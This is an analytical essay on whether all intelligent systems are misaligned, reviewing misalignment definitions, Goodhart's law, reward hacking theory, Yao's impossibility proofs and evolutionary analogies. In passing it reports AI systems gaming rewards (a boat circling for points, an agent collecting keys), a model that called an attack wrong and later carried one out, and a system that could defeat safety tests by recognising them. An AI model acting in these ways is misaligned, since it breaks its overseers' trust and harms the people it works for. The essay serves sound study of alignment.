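The choice of reference aim can by itself settle whether a system counts as misaligned. A critic who chooses the aim after seeing what the system does can always find someone whose aim conflicts with the system's, even if only serious harm counts. If a chess program wins every game, the critic can choose a spectator who has bet a house on the other player. But if the reference aim is whatever goal the program is now pursuing, the program can't be misaligned, because its goal and the reference aim are the same.

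Whether the claim is true also depends on which systems it covers. If it covers all possible systems, it is false if there could be even one chess program whose only goal is to win, built by people who want only that. Defenders of the claim would have to prove that such a program is impossible. If it covers only typical systems, a few exceptions would disprove "all typical systems are misaligned" but not "most typical systems are misaligned".

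People who hold that a system's purpose is what it does can't make the choice about causes, because they count everything a system does as part of its goal.

### Different, therefore misaligned

In an online debate about evolution, one participant argued that the parts of a process are always misaligned, because two parts that pulled in exactly the same direction would not be different.

But systems can differ without having different goals. Two nurses may have different ages, skills and opinions about football, yet both want the same patient to recover. Even goals that look different can lead to the same choices. An agent that scores three options 1, 2 and 3 will always choose the same one as an agent that scores them 10, 20 and 30.

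The argument works if "aligned" means "identical in every respect", but then nothing is aligned with anything except itself. The participant did not keep to that meaning. Elsewhere in the debate, they said that an alignment failure between genes and minds would have to end in the species' extinction, and that humans are a success because they are numerous. By that standard, humans have so far avoided the misalignment that the first meaning makes universal.

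*Reframing AI Loss of Control* offers a standard between these extremes. Two goals are aligned if pursuing one helps to achieve the other, misaligned if it puts the other at risk, and irrelevant to each other if it does neither. A delivery company wants its parcels to arrive, and its driver wants wages. These goals are different but aligned, because the driver earns the wages by delivering the parcels. The driver may also want to learn the guitar, which is irrelevant to the company as long as the driver practises outside working hours. The company only needs enough alignment where the driver's goals affect its own.

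By this standard, misalignment doesn't require a difference in goals. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes a chef and an assistant who each salt the food without knowing that the other does. Both want the food properly salted, but together they ruin it. The paper counts this as a misalignment of unstated goals, though it looks more like a pair of false beliefs, since the cooks could have prevented it by telling each other.

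### How much harm is serious?

An agent can fall short of the best possible result and still leave everyone better off. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, therefore compare an agent with two other reference points. One is the *baseline value*, which is what people would get if nobody deployed the agent. Performance below this value is detrimental but not always catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase.

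The second point is the *orthogonal value*, which is roughly the value of a world that has nothing to do with what people want. In the building game Minecraft, it would be the value of a map of random blocks where a player had spent years building a city. A malicious agent could do worse, for instance by building a city that the player would find horrifying. Marklund and colleagues call performance V *η-catastrophic*, for a number η between 0 and 1, if

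V ≤ baseline − η × (baseline − orthogonal)

In their worked example on a small grid, the baseline is about 7.8, the orthogonal value is 0, and no agent can score above 10. An agent that scores 9 is imperfect but useful, and one that scores 7.7 has knocked over a vase. An agent that scores 3.9 has destroyed half the value people would have had without it, so η is 0.5.

Measuring results doesn't distinguish between their causes, so a clumsy agent can score as badly as one with terrible goals. A claim about goal misalignment also needs a measure of how wrong a goal is. Thorstad (2026) points out in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that if misalignment only means having an undesirable goal, a system that put slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned. It would be neither surprising nor alarming if AI systems were misaligned to that degree.

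Thorstad describes two stronger notions that might justify alarm. In *catastrophic underweighting*, an agent gives far too little weight to the harm of some ways of taking power away from humanity. In *rapid swamping*, an agent values something else so highly that an achievable amount of it would outweigh that harm.

Suppose the correct score for the loss of human power is −1,000,000. An agent that scores it at −1,000 shows catastrophic underweighting. Another agent scores the loss correctly but adds 0.01 for every cup of green tea, without limit. It would accept the loss of human power in exchange for more than 100 million cups, so if it could arrange that many, this would be rapid swamping. If its total score for tea were capped at 500, it would not accept the loss for any amount of tea. The capped and uncapped agents could value the first cup equally, so an observer who knew only that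 value could not tell which agent was dangerous.

### One courier, two menus

A small difference in goals may not show in behaviour. Suppose a health office values crates of vaccines and crates of bandages equally, with a weight of 0.50 each, while its courier gives vaccines 0.52 and bandages 0.48. The office and the courier each score a load by multiplying the number of crates of each kind by the weight they give that kind, then adding the results. On Monday the depot offers loads A, B and C, and on Tuesday it adds D.

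| Load | Vaccines | Bandages | Office's score | Courier's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| B | 28 | 4 | 16 | 16.48 |
| C | 6 | 24 | 15 | 14.64 |
| D (Tuesday only) | 39 | 0 | 19.5 | 20.28 |

On Monday the office and the courier both prefer A, so nobody could tell from her choice that her weights are slightly off. On Tuesday the options are different. The office still prefers A, but the courier, whose goal hasn't changed, takes D.

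If any difference in goals counts as misalignment, she was already misaligned on Monday, because her weights differed from the office's. By the standard of *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, she was not misaligned, because she gave the office exactly what it wanted by pursuing her own goal.

Tuesday's disagreement isn't necessarily serious. The village gets no bandages, but by the office's own weights the loss is half a point out of 20. If the office thinks a village with no bandages is a disaster, its real goal is not a simple weighted sum, and it has described that goal badly.

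### From a weak premise to a strong conclusion

The weak reading causes problems when people use it to argue for a strong conclusion. Thorstad sets out a common argument roughly as follows: people will soon deploy many misaligned AI agents; misaligned agents would probably pursue some things, such as power, to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded; so many intelligent agents would probably pursue things to that degree.

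If "misaligned" covers the green tea lover, the first step is easy to believe, but the second is false or at least unsupported. If it means catastrophic underweighting or rapid swamping, the second step is much more plausible, but the first needs evidence. The argument looks easy only if "misaligned" has the weak meaning in one step and the strong meaning in the next. Thorstad gives a human example. Money would help with many of Thorstad's goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank, even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too.

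Thorstad doubts that the usual evidence fills the gap. Designers do reward the wrong things, and agents do learn to collect keys instead of opening chests, but many of these agents were very simple. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a language model now well behind the frontier, what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as fast as possible. It said it would not give everyone tumours to speed up the research, and gave sensible moral reasons.

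That answer shows that the model could state the right priorities, but it is weaker evidence that the model would act on them. Claude Mythos 5 also wrote that a real attack would not be okay and later carried one out. Still, Thorstad is right that people who predict catastrophe need to show more than some degree of misalignment.

Barnett and Gillen (2024), in *Without Fundamental Advances, Misalignment and Catastrophe Are the Default Outcomes of Training*, avoid this slide by defining an AI system as misaligned if it pursues a goal that differs from the one its creators intended by enough to lead to bad outcomes. The green tea lover isn't misaligned under this definition. Barnett and Gillen therefore have to argue that the difference will be large, and they spend most of the paper trying to do so.

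Barnett and Gillen's claim is also much narrower than the universal one. It concerns AI systems that could carry out scientific projects on the scale of curing cancer and that developers built in the usual way, by adjusting a program according to its outward behaviour. They argue that this method leaves much about the system's goals undetermined. They add that an aligned system of this kind is unlikely with current methods but not impossible, and that AI which writes fairly simple code can be both useful and safe. If they are right, that is alarming, but it would not show that office workers, ants or chess programs are misaligned.

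### Small differences under strong optimisation

Someone might concede that they have shown only that every system's goals are slightly off, but argue that this is enough because small differences grow when a system becomes powerful. The LessWrong commenter relied on this argument when warning that power turns a tiny misalignment into an enormous risk. It is the best defence of the weak reading, and it adds a premise without changing the claim's meaning.

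Carlsmith explains the reasoning in the essay *An even deeper atheism*, without endorsing it. Two similar sets of goals rank most familiar options in much the same way. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger range of options, where the rankings may differ. The best option by the optimiser's goals may then be no better, by the other set, than one picked at random.

The courier example shows how this would happen. She will trade up to 0.52/0.48, or about 1.083, crates of bandages for a crate of vaccines, while the office will trade only 1. They disagree only about swaps at rates between those two figures, and with one van she can't make many. Suppose she is now in charge of a whole country's medical supplies, and a dealer offers 100,000 crates of vaccines for 108,000 crates of bandages. She accepts because the swap is worth +160 points by her weights, though it is worth −4,000 by the office's.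 The office therefore loses 200 times the value of its favourite load because of a difference of 0.02 in the weights.

But the result depends on the price as well as on her power. At 109,000 crates of bandages she would refuse too. Prices also tend to rise as someone buys more. Suppose the first crate of vaccines costs half a crate of bandages, and each further crate costs 0.001 more than the last. The office would stop buying at 500 crates, having gained 62.5 points. The courier would go on to about 583, and the extra crates would reduce the office's gain by about 1.7 points, so she could have unlimited authority and still do very little damage.

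The harm from more power is also limited if the system's score for every available option is within e points of the correct score. At worst, the system overrates its favourite by e and underrates the best option by e, so the loss can't exceed 2e, however many options it searches. Barnett and Gillen accept that goals with limited error everywhere are not very vulnerable to strong optimisation. The dangerous goals have large errors somewhere. The courier's goal is dangerous in this way if the quantities can grow without limit, because an error of 0.02 per crate becomes 2,000 points over 100,000 crates.

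In practice it may be very hard to make sure that a goal has no large errors anywhere. *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic* describes such a guarantee as infeasible, since one small region of error is enough to break it. In the simple model of *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024), optimising a flawed measure does much more harm when extreme errors are relatively common.

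Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the defence its best mathematical support. They study agents that care about everything people care about and always want more of it, but may make different trade-offs. In one of their examples, a restaurant agent values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction, but could still serve as many meals as possible and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

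This doesn't show that *small* differences are dangerous, because the agents in the proof can give satisfaction any nonzero weight, however small. Cross and colleagues also say they proved only that such agents exist, not that training is likely to produce them, and that the result depends heavily on which combinations of meals and satisfaction are possible.

The best-known examples of slightly wrong goals are less slight than they seem. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, imagines an AI that shares all human values except boredom and fills the future with one excellent experience, repeated endlessly. This agent gives a whole part of human values zero weight, which is a much larger error than giving bandages a weight of 0.48 instead of 0.50. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, argues that small differences may not be catastrophic and that AI systems may learn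 human values well enough. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* reports her comparison with faces, which AI systems have learned so well that they never leave out the nose.

The comparison is more reassuring about missing parts than about strong optimisation. Producing a typical face differs from searching every possible image for the one that scores highest as a face, and the highest-scoring image might look very odd.

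To support the universal claim, then, the defence has to show four things about every intelligent system:

- Its goals come apart from the reference aim over options that it could actually reach.
- The resulting loss keeps growing with its power instead of levelling off, as it did when prices rose.
- The system pushes on to the extreme instead of stopping when it has enough.
- Nobody corrects it in time.

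Barnett and Gillen make a case for the third of these in AI systems that do large scientific projects, because ambitious work seems to require ambitious goals and developers can't reliably make those goals stop at a safe point. The claim is much less plausible for a shopkeeper who closes at six. It needn't be true of every powerful AI design either. For example, Cross and colleagues recommend looking at *quantilisers*, which choose among the better options instead of always taking the best.

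Carlsmith takes the reasoning to its limit by applying these conditions to everyone, and rejects the conclusion. On that reasoning, each person would be as dangerous to the others as a misaligned machine, because people's values differ at least slightly. Even two people who both want to maximise pleasure might have slightly different ideas of perfect pleasure. People could not trust their own later selves either, since reading a book or falling in love may change them a little. Carlsmith thinks that a great many people would do far better with such power than a machine that cared about nothing human.

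Even if the reasoning were sound, it would show what each of these people would do if they had unchecked power over everything, turned their values into one consistent goal and pursued it without limit. That could be a very good reason not to give anyone such power, but it would not show that a courier with one van who delivers what the office wanted is misaligned in any way the office should worry about.

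## Arguments from imperfect proxies and impossibility proofs

One common argument for universal misalignment is based on measurement, not on what a system would do with great power. A health office can't directly see how well applicants drive, so it hires couriers by their scores on a driving test. A school judges learning by exam marks, and a thermostat controls a room's temperature using its sensor reading. Each relies on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what someone wants. Every system has to rely on proxies, and no proxy is perfect, so on this argument every system is misaligned.

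Both premises are plausible. Whether the conclusion follows depends on how the proxy fails, and on whether the system wants a good reading on the proxy for its own sake or only uses it as evidence.

### Four ways a proxy fails

People who make this argument usually cite Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind it. In the paper's model, a regulator has a goal but knows too little to act on it directly, so it acts on a proxy. A Goodhart effect occurs when optimising the proxy breaks its statistical link with "a goal which the optimizer intends". By definition, then, the regulator wants the right thing from the start.

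| Variant | What goes wrong | At the health office | Cause of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Choosing high scores also means choosing luck | The top scorer drives well but also had a lucky day | Incomplete information, or a false belief if the office takes the score at face value |
| Extremal | The proxy stops tracking the goal at extreme values | Faster drivers are usually more skilled, but the very fastest are reckless | False belief |
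| Causal | Acting on the proxy changes its link with the goal | Coaching on the test course raises scores but not skill on mountain roads | False belief or side effect |
| Adversarial | Someone with other goals exploits the proxy | A thief practises for the test to get the job | The thief's divergent goal, and the office's false belief about the thief |

One of Manheim and Garrabrant's extremal examples is a wind gauge that reads low in winds stronger than it was built for. Anyone who uses it to predict storm damage will underestimate the damage from the worst storms. Their causal examples include a wind farm whose turbines slow the wind that the planners had measured. This can happen even if the planners understand the wind perfectly. If they foresee the slowdown and build anyway, they have accepted a side effect.

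In another, less clear causal example, a teacher changes pupils' marks, which makes the marks useless as a measure of learning. Manheim and Garrabrant treat the teacher as the regulator, whose goal is learning. But a teacher who does this knowingly probably cares more about the marks than about learning, which would be a divergent goal.

The "cobra effect" is an example of the adversarial variant. According to a story that may not be true, British officials in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people bred cobras to collect it. The breeders pursued the money competently. The officials still wanted fewer snakes, but were wrong about how people would respond.

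Only the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law requires a rival goal, and that goal belongs to someone other than the regulator. Yet Manheim and Garrabrant describe the whole class as "simple statistical misalignments". In that sense, a wind gauge that reads low in a gale is misaligned. *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* objects that any natural definition of Goodhart's law that includes the regressional variant seems very broad. The claim that every intelligent system is misaligned depends on that breadth, because the regressional variant is the only one Manheim and Garrabrant call unavoidable.

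### Why the top scorer disappoints

Suppose an applicant's score is true skill plus luck. Skill averages 100 and luck averages 0, and the two are independent and normally distributed with the same spread. The top applicant scores 130, which is 30 points above average. Because skill and luck vary equally, the best estimate attributes 15 of those points to each, so the applicant's expected skill is 115.

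More generally, if V stands for variance:

expected skill = average + [V(skill) / (V(skill) + V(luck))] × (score − average)

With equal variances, the fraction in brackets is one half.

Nobody in this example wants the wrong thing. The office wants good drivers, the applicant is trying to drive well, and the examiner is honest. The top scorer is still the best choice, even though someone who scored 120 has an expected skill of only 110.

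More information narrows the gap. If everyone takes k independent tests and the office averages the results, the fraction rises to k/(k + 1), which is 80% for four tests and 90% for nine. It never reaches 100%, but the office can make the gap as small as it likes by adding more tests.

The office can also correct its expectations. *Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that the regressional variant is the easiest to overcome, because Bayes' rule can be used to work out how far to discount a noisy score. An office that expects a skill of 115 will be right on average about the driver it hired, though it may still have missed the best one.

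*The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) describes the same effect in business decisions. If managers choose the option with the highest estimated value, they should expect it to turn out worse than its estimate, even if the estimates are unbiased. For example, suppose three delivery routes take equally long, and the planner's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one hour. On average, the route that looks fastest will take about 50 minutes longer than estimated.

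Large errors can do more damage. Suppose the scoring machine is usually accurate enough but gives one applicant in a thousand a random number between 0 and 1,000. With 10,000 applicants, the highest score will almost certainly be one of the random ones, so the office would do no better than if it had chosen at random. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* uses *weak* Goodhart's law for cases where pushing a measure too far is useless, and *strong* for cases where it does harm. If most of the random scores occurred because reckless drivers jolted the machine, the top scorer would probably be worse than average.

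*Catastrophic Goodhart* studies this problem in language models. Developers often train a model to score highly on a learned reward function, while penalising it for moving too far from the original model. If extreme scoring errors are rare enough, relaxing the penalty lets the best-scoring models become arbitrarily useful. If extreme errors are more common, some models can earn enormous scores while being no more useful than the original. In the open-source reward functions studied, extreme errors appeared to be of the rarer, less dangerous kind.

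### When can a proxy be safe to optimise?

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, give the proxy argument its strongest mathematical support. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they ever disagree about which of two policies is better. With J₁ and J₂ as the average total rewards, this means that there are policies π and π′ for which

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

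If there is no such pair, the functions are *unhackable*. Ties don't count as disagreements.

One of their examples is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values each clean room at 1. A proxy that counts only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner prefers the other two. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's preference between any two of the eight combinations. Because it omits the kitchen, at worst it scores two combinations equally when the owner prefers one of them.

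That changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy cleans only the attic, every day, and another cleans the kitchen every day and the attic nine days in ten. The proxy scores them 1 and 0.9, but the owner scores them 1 and 1.9. A similar example can be built whenever a proxy gives equal scores to two policies that the owner ranks differently. If the better policy is given a small chance of doing something the proxy scores badly, its proxy score falls below the other's, though the owner still prefers it.

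Skalse and colleagues prove that this problem is general. If the robot may use every policy, including random ones, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. The same is true of any set of policies that allows small adjustments in every direction. Considering only policies that score close to the best on the proxy doesn't help, because that set allows such adjustments too.

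The result changes if the robot has only a finite list of policies. As long as at least two of them behave differently, every reward function forms an unhackable pair with some other reward function that ranks the policies differently and doesn't score them all the same. So the strict result depends on allowing a continuous range of policies, and a proxy that is unsafe for one system may be safe for another with fewer options.

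The theorem also doesn't measure how bad a disagreement is or how likely the system is to encounter it. A robot that maximises the attic-and-bedroom score cleans both rooms every day, which gives the owner at least two thirds of the possible value. Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" and say that a hackable reward is far from guaranteed to be hacked. They cite experiments in which optimising a deliberately flawed reward led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

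*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a less strict definition, by Laidlaw and colleagues. It considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under some reference policy, such as what people do now. Such a proxy is hackable if maximising it would give a worse true result than the reference policy does. Suppose the owner's present cleaner tosses a coin for each room and so cleans 1.5 rooms a day on average. The robot with the attic-and-bedroom score cleans at least two, so its proxy is not hackable. A robot scored only on the attic might clean just one, so its proxy is hackable. The paper proves that the reward functions its method repairs are not hackable in this sense.

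Even a badly hackable proxy doesn't show that the system using it has the wrong goal. A nurse who uses a thermometer to find out whether a patient has a fever will want to replace it if it breaks. A nurse who only wants a low reading might put the thermometer in cold water, and a more accurate thermometer would not change what that nurse wants. The boat that circled for points resembles the second nurse. So do some universities that, according to a report Skalse and colleagues cite, rejected their best applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

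The proxy argument would have to show that every system is like the second nurse to prove that every system has misaligned goals, and imperfect measures alone can't show that. A health office that replaces its driving test when good scorers start crashing is using the test as evidence of safe driving, not as its goal. A perfect measure would not rule out a wrong goal either, since the agent that collected useless keys had an accurate reward throughout training.

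### What *The Alignment Trap* proves

Other arguments try to prove mathematically that alignment is impossible. *The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) begins with the "Enumeration Paradox". Developers use machine learning because they can't list all the rules for a complex task. But Yao argues that to teach a system a safety rule, they need examples that cover the rule completely, which requires the list they couldn't write. Yao concludes that perfect safety through machine learning is logically impossible.

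The weak step is the claim that the examples must be complete. People learn to recognise dogs without anyone listing every possible dog, and machine learning is useful because it can generalise in a similar way. Generalisation can fail, so this reply doesn't guarantee perfect safety, but it removes the contradiction.

Yao formally defines alignment in terms of outputs. An output is safe if it does no harm, and a system's *alignment error* is the share of possible inputs to which it gives an unsafe output. A system is perfectly aligned if its error is zero. The definition doesn't mention goals or beliefs, so a navigation app that sends one driver in a million up a closed road is imperfectly aligned, even if nothing in it favours closed roads.

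The paper also makes four assumptions:

- The system is flexible enough to produce any pattern of yes-or-no answers on some large set of inputs.
- It counts as safe only if someone has proved that it won't cause catastrophic harm on any input.
- More alignment error never means less risk.
- Society tolerates less and less error as systems become more capable.

From these Yao argues for five barriers, any one of which is supposed to make alignment impossible.

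| Barrier | The argument | What it would show about the system's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | Safe settings take up no volume among all possible settings | Nothing, because it classifies settings by their outputs |
| Computational | Nobody can check safety in a practical time | Nothing, because it limits the inspector |
| Statistical | Disasters are too rare to learn from | Nothing, because it concerns missing information |
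| Informational | There are too many safety rules to store | Nothing, because it concerns limited capacity |
| Dynamic | Training for ability tends to undo safety | Possibly something, if the training changes what the system pursues |

Yao's geometric proof has a mistake. Yao assigns each network a safety margin that varies continuously with the network's settings and must be at least ε for the network to be safe. Yao then claims that even a network whose margin exceeds ε has unsafe networks arbitrarily close to it, but continuity implies the opposite. If the required margin is 1 and a network has 1.2, all sufficiently small changes to its settings will leave it above 1, so the safe settings around it take up some volume. Yao also reports a simulation in which 186 of 50,000 random policies (0.372%) met a safety threshold. That makes safe policies rare, but if they took up no volume, a random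 sample should have included none.

According to a related theorem, safe policies become extremely rare as systems become more flexible. With four yes-or-no inputs, there are 16 possible cases and 65,536 policies, each a different way of answering yes or no in every case. The proof assumes, but does not show, that only one policy is safe, which makes the safe share one in 65,536. If safety dictated the answer in only two of the 16 cases, a quarter of all policies would be safe. Scarcity also matters less because nobody chooses a policy at random. Pocket calculators produce correct multiplication tables, even though these are a tiny fraction of all possible tables of numbers.

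The computational barrier has a better basis. Yao shows that a general method for checking perfect safety would also have to solve a notoriously hard problem in logic, deciding whether a formula is true whatever values its variables take. With 40 true-or-false variables, there are about a trillion cases to check. But an AI system may be perfectly safe even if nobody can verify it.

This proof also covers only error rates below 2⁻ᵐ, where m is the number of yes-or-no inputs. For 30 or more inputs, that is less than one in a billion, the rate Yao thinks society will demand. Testers could check for that rate by sampling. If three billion random trials produced no failures, the true rate would probably be below about one in a billion. The trials would take about 35 days at 1,000 decisions a second, a speed Yao uses as an example. Sampling doesn't give the worst-case guarantee Yao wants, though,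 and a system that recognised the test could defeat it.

Yao calculates that a one-in-a-billion error rate at that speed would mean about 31 catastrophic failures a year. This counts every error as a catastrophe, but the paper defines catastrophic failures as those that cause harm above a critical threshold, so most of the 31 could be trivial.

Of the five barriers, the dynamic one comes closest to being about goals. Yao argues that ability depends on learning broad patterns, while safety depends on sharp exceptions that further training tends to smooth away. This could happen in some systems, but the paper offers only a short proof sketch, and losing an exception could equally mean that the system forgot a rule or that it stopped caring about it.

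Yao defends worst-case analysis by arguing that capable systems whose objectives conflict with human values will search for the rare situations in which safeguards fail. That may well be true, but Yao assumes that these systems have misaligned goals, so the theorems can't count as evidence that all systems have them.

Two other theorems are easy to misread as claims about every system, but even if their proofs are sound, they show only that a bad system could exist. The first is that for any finite set of tests, some unsafe policy passes them all. The second is that for any list of alignment techniques, there is some policy that none of them fixes.

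### Harmless creases counted as catastrophes

In a later paper, *On the Mathematical Impossibility of Safe Universal Approximators* (2025), Yao makes a similar argument about *universal approximators*. These are systems, such as sufficiently large neural networks, that can imitate any continuous function to any desired accuracy. Yao uses "catastrophe" to mean a point where a tiny change in the input causes a large change in the output. Yao argues that useful tasks are full of such points, so a useful network must contain them too, which makes perfect alignment impossible.

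A sudden change in output isn't necessarily harmful. A thermostat set to 18°C should switch the heating on at 17.9 and off at 18.1, and a smoother response would make it work less well.

The definition is even looser for the most common kind of network, which uses units called ReLUs. A ReLU outputs zero for a negative input and repeats a positive one. Its graph has a crease at zero but no jump, so moving the input from −0.001 to 0.001 moves the output only from 0 to 0.001. Yao nevertheless counts the creases as catastrophic boundaries, and calculates that a network of 100 units would be catastrophically unstable over about 43% of its inputs. By a similar calculation, the largest safe network has a complexity of about 0.00003, measured in units or parameters. A network with a single unit would exceed that limit by a factor of more than 30,000 despite being harmless, so the limit doesn't measure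 danger.

Yao also infers what a network does from what it *can* imitate. A network that can imitate any function can imitate dangerous ones, just as anyone who can write a letter can write a threatening one, but this doesn't show that it will. As further evidence, the paper cites adversarial examples, which are inputs with changes too small for people to notice that make a network give a badly wrong answer. These are a real weakness, but a network that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign because someone altered a few pixels is wrong about the sign. It need not have a hostile goal, even if the person who altered the pixels does.

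According to one corollary, any AI system able to solve the alignment problem must itself be "unaligned". In the proof, such a system must be a universal approximator, universal approximators have dense catastrophes, and the system is therefore unaligned. This equates "not perfectly predictable" with "not aligned". A doctor who would misread a cleverly forged X-ray is not perfectly reliable, but may still want exactly what the patient wants.

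Yao accepts that neural networks are very useful in practice, because ordinary inputs seldom trigger these failures and many tasks tolerate some error. Yao calls what remains "residual uncontrollability". It is a reason to use safeguards, but it is not evidence of what the networks are trying to do.

### Four obstacles for robots

Van Lier, Marinucci and colleagues (2026), in *Acceptable Misalignment*, draw a more practical lesson from the impossibility of perfection. They study robots that keep learning after their designers have finished, and ask how to make them act on human values. One option is to build robots that are moral agents themselves. Van Lier and colleagues doubt this is feasible, and point out that such robots might not share our values anyway.

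The other option is to give the robots a set of values to follow. Van Lier and colleagues draw four challenges to this from earlier work on value alignment, and infer from them that full alignment is "both theoretically and practically impossible".

| Challenge | How a gap could arise | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the values | The people who choose don't represent everybody | People disagree about the reference aim, and the robot may have no fault |
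| Which values they choose | They leave out something important or rank it too low | The robot gives part of the aim too little weight, perhaps because its designers had a false belief about what people want |
| Genuine value change | People's values change and the robot's instructions don't | The reference aim has moved. The robot has a false belief if it would accept an update, and a divergent goal if it wouldn't |
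| Technical realisation | Designers can't convey the values in full | False belief, execution error or divergent goal, depending on what the robot learned |

The four problems don't support the word "impossible" equally well. The paper mostly says that each problem *might* arise. Designers might leave out an important value, for example, but that doesn't prove they always will. And it may be possible to teach a robot the few values that matter for folding laundry, even though teaching it every human value is difficult.

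The best argument that alignment is impossible in theory is that people disagree. If one resident of a care home wants a shared robot to report every resident's falls to relatives and another wants it to report none, no robot can satisfy both. But a human nurse couldn't either, so the argument supports only the trivial reading of the claim that every intelligent system is misaligned.

The main conclusion of van Lier and colleagues doesn't depend on the four challenges being the same kind of problem. They want society to ask when the remaining risk is acceptable, rather than only trying to maximise alignment. Any of the four could leave some risk, and a resident who trips over a robot needs protection whatever the cause. They compare this to a playground, where children will sometimes fall however carefully it is designed. Nobody would say the playground had the wrong goal, but its designers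 can still limit how far children fall and soften the ground.

They call a remaining risk acceptable if it is limited, the decision to tolerate it is publicly justified, and people can revise that judgement later. Low probability isn't enough, because a rare disaster may be unacceptable if it is irreversible. A frequent fault may be tolerable if it is easy to repair, and a small risk may be unfair if it falls entirely on workers or vulnerable users. The EU's AI Act similarly requires providers of high-risk systems to judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

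Several of the paper's "misalignment" incidents have little to do with goals. A humanoid robot may be able to move in ways no human can, so people nearby misjudge what it will do. A user may ask a chatbot for medical advice it isn't equipped to give. A self-driving car may wrongly predict the behaviour of a hurried driver who ignores a traffic sign. Van Lier and colleagues recommend a different remedy for each kind of mismatch, such as changing the robot's appearance or restricting where people use it. They can group these incidents when adding up the remaining risk, but they have to separate them to decide what to fix.

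## The argument from evolution and biology

One of the best-known arguments for universal misalignment concerns human minds, which had no designer. They are a product of natural selection, the process in which heritable traits become more common because the organisms that carry them leave more surviving offspring. For hundreds of millions of years, selection favoured animals that were good at reproducing. Humans eventually became clever enough to work out how to leave as many descendants as possible, but they invented contraception. Proponents conclude that if such a long process produced minds that want something other than to reproduce as much as possible, nobody should expect a company or a programmer to do better.

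The supposed goal of natural selection is *inclusive fitness*, which counts the genes an individual passes on through its own offspring, plus those it helps its relatives pass on, since they share some of its genes. The claim that every intelligent system is misaligned follows only if selection aims at fitness, people pursue something else, and every other intelligent system resembles people in this respect.

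### What people want

The easiest part to defend is that people pursue things other than genetic fitness. In *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares imagines an offer to replace someone's enjoyment of scenery and art with a reasoning module. The module would be better at what the enjoyment evolved to do, such as leading its owner to safe places with plenty of food. The offer would also compensate for any lost appeal to mates. Anyone who cared only about fitness would accept, but Soares would refuse, as most people surely would. A starker offer is to die now and have one's atoms rearranged into something that spreads one's genes as effectively as possible.

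People care about their children, but apparently not for the sake of the children's genomes. If children could move from flesh to silicon, their parents would probably still love them. Soares concedes that no small change to human psychology would raise fitness dramatically, because selection would already have produced it.

A reader of the post pointed out in a comment that evolutionary psychologists have held much the same view since the late 1980s. Animals carry out inherited *adaptations*, such as a taste for sugar or an attachment to kin, rather than calculating their fitness. These adaptations used to correlate with fitness. *Evolutionary mismatch* occurs when the surroundings change and an adaptation stops working well. A taste for sugar was useful when sweet food was mostly ripe fruit, but is less useful when chocolate is easy to get.

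A mismatch between goal and function doesn't require intelligence. *Goal Attributions in Biology* (Okasha, 2022) distinguishes a behaviour's goal from its function, which is the benefit that led selection to favour it. Freshwater plankton move up and down during the day to keep the light around them roughly constant, which experimenters can test with artificial lights. The function of the movement is probably to avoid predators, so a misplaced lamp could lead the plankton towards them. People who use condoms differ from the plankton mainly in understanding what they are doing. They already know that sex can lead to pregnancy, so better information would not change their behaviour.

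### Does selection aim at anything?

Okasha takes it as settled that the evolutionary process has no goal, although its products may have goals. For example, a salmon can be trying to reach the stream where it hatched even though evolution did not aim to produce salmon. In a review of Okasha's 2018 book *Agents and Goals in Evolution*, published under the same title, Wilson reports Okasha's conclusion that there is no theoretical justification for the general claim that selection maximises fitness.

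Kaj Sotala goes further in *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023). Suppose a breeder who likes pale moths owns 100 moths. Each moth carries two copies of the one gene that determines colour, and each copy is either pale or dark. Thirty-six moths have two pale copies, 48 have one of each and 16 have two dark copies. The breeder lets all of the first group breed, three quarters of the second and half of the third. Each moth that breeds contributes 100 copies to the next generation. The original 120 pale copies become 5,400, which is a fitness of 45. The 80 dark copies become 2,600, a fitness of 32.5.

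The breeder was selecting for pale colour, not fitness. The two numbers only measure how strongly the breeder favoured one version of the gene, and any trait the breeder had chosen would have ended up with the higher fitness. Birds had a similar effect on England's wild peppered moths by eating the ones they could see most easily. Pale moths were harder to see until soot blackened their surroundings, which gave dark moths the advantage. When the air cleared, pale moths regained it. Sotala concludes that selection favours different traits at different times and that fitness measures how strongly it favours them.

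Selection can lower a population's average fitness. Bushes that evolve trunks shade their neighbours and take over. But once every plant has a trunk, they all shade one another, spend energy on wood and produce less fruit than the bushes did.

A critic replied that the wild moths' colours, unlike the breeder's taste, were not arbitrary. Each colour spread when it helped moths survive and reproduce, so survival and reproduction explain all the changes. This seems right, but a process can have a single explanation without having an aim. Physics explains why a marble always comes to rest at the bottom of a bowl, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel, whose account of goals Okasha discusses, thought that any good definition of a goal should exclude this case.

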